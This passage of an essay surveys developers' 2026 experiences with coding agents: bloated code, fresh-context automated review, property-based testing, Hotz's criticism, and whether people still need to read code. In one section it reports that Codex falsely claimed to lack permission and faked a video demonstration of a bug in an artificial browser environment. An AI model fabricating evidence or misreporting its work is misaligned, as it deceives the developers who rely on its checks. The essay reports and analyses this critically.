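| Fixes that fit only one example | No | *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*; a reader of Newport |
| Unsaved tests and analysis code | No | *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* |
| Developers who can't explain their own code | No | addyo; a reader of Newport |

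Agents may still have been leaving dead code and failing to ask good questions, even though those two rows are empty. People write about the faults that take up their time, and dead code takes up none until somebody edits it by mistake. A developer who spends an afternoon undoing a wrong assumption will remember the assumption, but may never consider that the agent could have asked.

The reports are also not fully independent. Commenters in the January thread could see Karpathy's whole list, and the first to reply called it "spot on". Osmani then used material from the thread in his essay. He paraphrases shawabawa3's comment about gradually giving up writing code by hand to warn about fading skills, but he leaves out the next part, where shawabawa3 says that the code has improved.

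Zechner mentions Karpathy's autoresearch, so he may well have read the January notes too. The New York author and the developer who spent a week trimming another team's feature show no sign of following Karpathy, and both describe specific work in enough detail to show what went wrong. Their accounts are better evidence for his complaints about bloat than Osmani's longer list. However, the New York project used the same generation of models as Karpathy, so its results may not apply to later ones.

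## Developers who judged the faults differently

Programmers can agree that agents write bloated code and still disagree about whether it matters. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to Karpathy on X within three days of the notes. According to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, the agent had written all of Cherny's code for more than two months ("I don't even make small edits by hand," he wrote), and he had shipped 22 pull requests the previous day and 27 the day before that.

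Cherny didn't dispute that agents overcomplicate code and leave dead code behind. He bet that better models would fix both problems, and meanwhile his team had Claude review its own code.

Cherny was working very differently from Karpathy. At 27 pull requests a day, he was finishing one about every 18 minutes of an eight-hour day. A month earlier, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, he had counted 259 pull requests in thirty days, with 40,000 lines added and 38,000 removed, or about 300 changed lines per pull request. If the January ones were similar, 27 of them contained roughly 8,000 changed lines. That is far more than anyone can read closely in a day, so he can't have been checking the agent's work line by line.

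The December figures are mildly encouraging about bloat, because the agent removed 38 lines for every 40 it added. However, moving a function to another file also counts as removing and adding its lines.

Cherny also wrote that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code came from AI. A company spokesperson told Nolan the share was 70–90%, and about 90% for Claude Code. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so both had a reason to make the share sound high. A high share is also compatible with the faults Karpathy listed, since he found them while delegating 80% of his coding to agents.

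### Review by a session that hasn't seen the work

"At Anthropic we use claude -p for this on every PR," Cherny wrote of his stopgap, as quoted in eWeek's *'I Don't Write Code Anymore'* (2026). The command `claude -p` runs Claude Code on one written prompt with nobody at the keyboard. Programmers call the method fresh-context review, because the reviewing session has not seen the work that produced the code. Take the agent that deleted the imaginary shop's three-second pause while adding order numbers to payments:

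1. The agent finishes the change. Its session contains the owner's request, the files it read, and its own reasoning that the pause looked like a mistake.
2. The agent opens a pull request.
3. A script runs `claude -p` with a prompt such as "Look for bugs, dead code and needless complexity in this change."
4. The new session receives the diff and can open the rest of the project, but it has no access to the first conversation. In the diff it finds a deleted comment explaining that the bank ignores repeat charges sent within two seconds.
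5. The reviewer reports the problem or restores the pause, and a person decides whether to merge the result.

Starting a new session matters because a model's output depends on everything in its context, including its own earlier reasoning. If the owner asked the first session whether the change was correct, the context would still include the model's argument for deleting the pause, and the model might well repeat it.

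MenuGen's email matching would be harder to catch this way. Nothing in that diff contradicts the assumption that customers use one address, so the reviewer would have to identify the problem unprompted. The reviewer is also the same model, or a closely related one, with the same habits. A fresh context removes the first session's reasoning but doesn't add information about customers.

Using several reviewers helps if they miss different things. If one reviewer catches a particular bug 40% of the time, five independent reviewers would all miss it only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). But if this model nearly always misses the bug, the other four reviewers add very little.

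In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a Code Review feature that sends a team of agents to look for bugs in every pull request. Code output per engineer at the company was up 200% that year, and reviews had become the bottleneck, according to *Code Review & Test Time Compute* (2026), an unofficial summary of Cherny's posts. Cherny had used the feature for a few weeks and said it caught many real bugs he would have missed.

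Cherny told a conference that by June the reviewers had distinct personas and caught "pretty much every bug", although a human still approved each change. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*, comments that this claim depends heavily on the words "pretty much". Cherny also cannot count the bugs that neither Claude nor anyone else has found. By contrast, single reviewers in the independent BOBA experiment were barely better than chance at judging finished code.

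In notes on how Anthropic uses its own tools, which cover models as recent as Fable 5, Willison reports that people still review critical changes to Claude Code by hand. The team increasingly leaves the "outer layers" of the product to automated review. This is fairly close to Karpathy's advice to watch agents on the code that matters, but Anthropic seems to think that less of its code needs watching.

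### Luu's case for testing instead of reading

The programmer Dan Luu is also comfortable shipping code that no human has reviewed, but he relies on tests. He had good reason to distrust what an agent reports. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding from Galapagos Island*, he describes asking Codex in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a user interface bug.

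Codex first attributed the bug to a change made after the period Luu had told it to search, so that change could not have been the cause. After one or two more wrong answers, it named a plausible change and reported that it had confirmed this with a test. Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex falsely replied that it lacked permission, then offered a video from another browser setup instead.

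The video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu still felt that something was wrong, so he tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had faked the demonstration by building an artificial browser environment in which the feature would appear to break.

This is worse than an unchecked wrong assumption, because Luu asked for a check and the agent produced false evidence. A reviewer who accepted videos or passing tests as proof would have approved the wrong explanation.

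Luu's reaction, only partly a joke, was to use many more agents. His confidence comes from his first decade of work, at the chip designer Centaur. The company had about 20 logic designers, 20 test engineers, and around 1,000 machines constantly running tests. It did not review code by default and wrote almost no tests by hand. According to Luu, it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

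Most of Centaur's machines generated new tests at random, a method called fuzzing or property-based testing. The programmer writes a rule that must always hold, and a program tries huge numbers of inputs to find one that breaks it. For MenuGen, the rule could be that every successful payment raises the balance of the user who clicked "buy" and nobody else's. A test that picks the sign-in and checkout email addresses separately would make the email matching fail almost immediately.

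As with an ordinary test, however, somebody has to think of picking them separately. Luu reports that agents are weak at this. The fuzzers they write find real bugs in most projects within minutes but miss basic cases, because the models don't work out how the inputs should vary. The ordinary tests that agents write are no better. Luu quotes Em Chu, a compiler engineer, who calls them "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review".

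Luu's method still needs a person, who spends their time on the tests rather than the diffs. He has not managed to build a loop of agents that improves software without outside feedback. His loops become less productive when he leaves them alone for a few days. One of his more successful systems turns customers' support tickets into proposed bug fixes, and a human reviews each fix because his employer has a traditional workflow.

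Centaur's record therefore shows that a team can do without routine code review, given enough testing, but not that a team of agents can, because people wrote Centaur's designs and half of the engineers were testing specialists. Luu tells companies that consider skipping review too risky that they already ship perhaps a thousand times as many bugs per person while relying on it. That is a fair criticism of review, but a company that dropped it without building tests like Centaur's would presumably ship even more bugs.

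### Back to writing by hand

On 26 January, the day Karpathy posted his notes, a Substack author called atmoio drew the opposite conclusion from similar experience in an essay titled "After two years of vibecoding, I'm back to writing by hand". A copy of that day's Hacker News front page on frontpage shows the essay with 242 points after two hours. Given the timing, it probably wasn't a response to Karpathy, which makes it better evidence than many of the reports that followed his list.

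The central complaint was that agents write "units of changes that look good in isolation" without regard for the program as a whole. A change can follow the prompt, pass its tests and look sensible to a reviewer, but still make the program a little harder to work on.

The imaginary shop could easily get into this state. One agent adds a discount for new customers and calculates it on the checkout page. Another adds a discount for large orders and calculates it when the shop charges the card. A third adds gift vouchers in the module that prints receipts. Each pull request is short and correct, but the shop now calculates prices in three places. A customer who uses a voucher on a large order may see one total on the checkout page and another on the receipt. A reviewer who reads one diff at a time never sees all three calculations together.

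Karpathy's list doesn't quite include this fault. He complained about code that a reviewer can recognise as too long, but with this fault no single change looks wrong. SlopCodeBench probably comes closest to measuring it with structural erosion, which increased as agents extended their own programs.

One reader asked whether scheduled cleanup would solve the problem. Someone, apparently atmoio, replied that an agent would not notice on its own that boilerplate was repeated across many services. If told to look for it, the agent would find the laziest way to combine the copies "into some ungodly abstraction". Another reader disagreed, saying that two or three rounds of automated review usually caught repeated code.

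The essay also claimed that its author was faster than the AI "when you price everything in". When a reader asked whether anyone had measured this, the reply called it a "holistic assessment", based on a few weeks of rewriting the code by hand. METR's trial found that programmers are poor judges of their own speed with AI, and there is no reason to think they judge it better after giving up the tools. A rewrite is also easier than a first version, because the programmer already knows what the program has to do and where the difficulties are.

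The same commenter makes a better argument about instructions. The commenter concedes that agents can respect a program's architecture if someone warns them about its traps, but asks "how will you know the traps" before attempting the problem. Many programmers find them by writing the code. This would explain why CLAUDE.md rules work best for mistakes that have already happened.

Others ended up in between. One commenter had gone from "100% all-in vibecoding" to using AI for less than 40% of the work. The disillusioned engineer in Newport's essay went back to writing most code by hand and kept the models for narrow jobs "like writing tests or throw-away scripts". If Luu is right about the quality of agents' tests, using the models for scripts is safer than using them for tests.

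### Hotz's warning about errors that are harder to see

George Hotz, known for unlocking the first iPhone at 17 and later founding the driver-assistance company comma.ai, made the harshest case against coding agents. In his blog post "The Eternal Sloptember", published on 24 May 2026, he argued that bringing agents into software development would prove to be one of the industry's most expensive mistakes.

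George Hotz had spent six months trying different models and tools, partly on his own project tinygrad, according to The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"*. He found that they produced prototypes quickly but got the fine details wrong. He attributed this to language models imitating the distribution of existing programs. As the imitation improves, the remaining errors look more like good code and become "harder and harder to detect". Clean syntax is no longer a sign that a competent person has thought about the code.

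Hotz expected large organisations to suffer most, because their weaker developers can't spot the flawed output. These developers could also produce much more code than before, so their colleagues would have more code to check for flaws.

Part of this argument fits the evidence well. Karpathy had said that syntax errors had given way to subtle conceptual ones, and the false claims that Wang, Huang and colleagues found in agents' reasoning mostly concerned functions that really exist. But errors can become harder to detect while doing less harm overall. Suppose an old model makes ten mistakes a week, nine that crash the program and one that goes unnoticed. A new model makes three, one that crashes the program and two that go unnoticed. The typical mistake is now harder to find and there are twice as many hidden ones, although the total has fallen by 70%. If the new model made only one mistake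 a week and it was always hidden, Hotz's description would still be accurate, but the program would have no more hidden mistakes than before and none of the crashes.

Hotz went further and said that today's kind of language model will never really be able to program. Later results weigh heavily against that claim. Hotz cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that intelligence means finding solutions in unfamiliar situations rather than imitating old ones. Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Its reviewers used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks before the launch and placed Astra among the first models to be "fully capable AI Engineers".

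The warning about cost doesn't depend on that claim. Huxiu reports that Uber used up its 2026 Claude Code budget early, and that its managers admitted the extra spending had not proportionally increased what the company delivered. This is one company, and a poor return on tokens is a much smaller problem than a ruined codebase.

Cherny answers complaints about cost by comparing the bill with an engineer's salary. His main example is Jarred Sumner, who used agents to rewrite the JavaScript runtime Bun in another programming language in six days. Cherny estimated that a human team would have needed about a year. Lichtenberg cautions that Sumner created Bun and knows it better than anyone. A rewrite also suits agents unusually well, since the old version shows what the new one should do. Uber's budget and Bun's rewrite are weak evidence about ordinary teams adding features to ordinary products.

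Karpathy doesn't appear to have answered Hotz, although Huxiu presents the two as having a public quarrel. Karpathy had joined Anthropic five days before Hotz's post, which The Decoder sets beside Karpathy's April complaint about "really gross" code. The two men agreed surprisingly closely about what the code looked like. Karpathy thought a skilled person supervising agents could still get far more than ten times as much done, whereas Hotz thought most organisations would not have enough people able to supervise.

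### Whether better models fixed the faults

Cherny's prediction has partly come true. Agents' code became much less verbose during 2026, although the SlopCodeBench scores for structure improved less. Luu used agents heavily from late 2025, and he describes some faults that no benchmark measures.

Agents used to contradict the instructions in his AGENTS.md a few times a day. After he added a line telling them to reread their instructions whenever the tool had compressed a long conversation, the contradictions fell to about one every week or two. Later he no longer seemed to need the line. He isn't sure the line ever had any effect, since the tools may have improved or his luck may have changed.

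Poor judgement about what to try lasted longer. Luu wanted a program that could play the board game Azul, and every approach that GPT-5.1 and 5.2 suggested was bad. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 later proposed many of the same ideas. After 15 to 20 corrections, Fable 5 could continue productively by itself, but the other two could not. With Luu's direction, which took about five hours of his time, even the older GPT models had produced a program stronger than the best human players.

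Here the better model made the same mistakes but recovered from them more easily. That is progress, but a programmer who doesn't recognise a bad idea won't make the 15 corrections. Luu thinks agents help experts more than beginners for reasons like this.

His evidence is one person's experience, mostly on problems he chose, and it predates the models of autumn 2026. He also warns against trusting impressions like these. When he ran the same small benchmarks dozens of times, the results varied so much that the best setup could easily score below the worst in a single run. A developer who tries a new model once and finds that it no longer overcomplicates code may just have had a good run.

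Cherny told the June conference that maintainability and security had become the next bottlenecks after writing and reviewing code. His company, Anthropic, now runs Claude routines that keep improving its codebase. Four and a half months after his reply to Karpathy, agents' code still needed regular cleaning, and other agents were doing it. His bet would still succeed if that works, but it means paying to run agents on the same code more than once. Agents would also have to clean up more than they spoil. Snorkel AI wrote in an undated post that the models of the time tended to make messy code worse.

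Luu found some support for the idea. He gave reviewing agents the personas of well-known programmers, and the one based on Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, tended to resist needless complexity. These reviews kept his loops on track for longer but could not replace him. He got the best results by adding agents whose job was to disagree and by making agents run code to test their theories. When he only asked for the cause of a bug, about half of the explanations were wrong, and requiring the agent to test its explanation removed most of the wrong ones. A model can apparently review another model's work quite well when it can run code to check its claims, which helps much more with bugs than with awkward design.

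### Whether people still need to read the code

Developers disagree most sharply about who will read code in the future. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon, and who had also stopped writing code by hand, predicted that developers will soon stop reviewing it by hand too. The researcher accepted most of the pessimists' premises. Roon expected AI mistakes to take down entire systems and the bugs to be hard to find, but thought they would eventually be fixed.

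How acceptable this is depends on the harm done before the fault is fixed. If the imaginary shop shows the wrong total on a few receipts for a week, the owner apologises and refunds some money, but a hospital can't handle a wrong dose that way. Roon's prediction also relies on agents being able to repair programs that no person understands.

One of atmoio's readers described a case in which that failed. An agent had built a feature in which several objects passed the same job back and forth, and later even Claude Opus 4.6 could not follow the code. It repeatedly wrote "Actually, on closer inspection..." and proposed a solution that wouldn't work. The reader concluded that models depend on clean code even more than people do. Pan and colleagues found little sign of this, but their study covered only three small changes.

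Luu's position suggests a compromise in which teams use strict tests instead of reading the code wherever they can state what the program must do. He warns that when agents make hundreds or thousands of changes a day, anything the tests don't protect "will rapidly degrade". Tests rarely protect readability, so a team that follows his method should expect to lose it and needs to be fairly sure that nobody will want readable code later.

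People also pass on knowledge that isn't in the code. New engineers on Cherny's team have told him that they talk to Claude so much that they don't get to meet their colleagues, and Anthropic now encourages them to program in pairs. If only the person who added the shop's three-second pause knows the reason for it, a new engineer who asks only Claude won't learn it.
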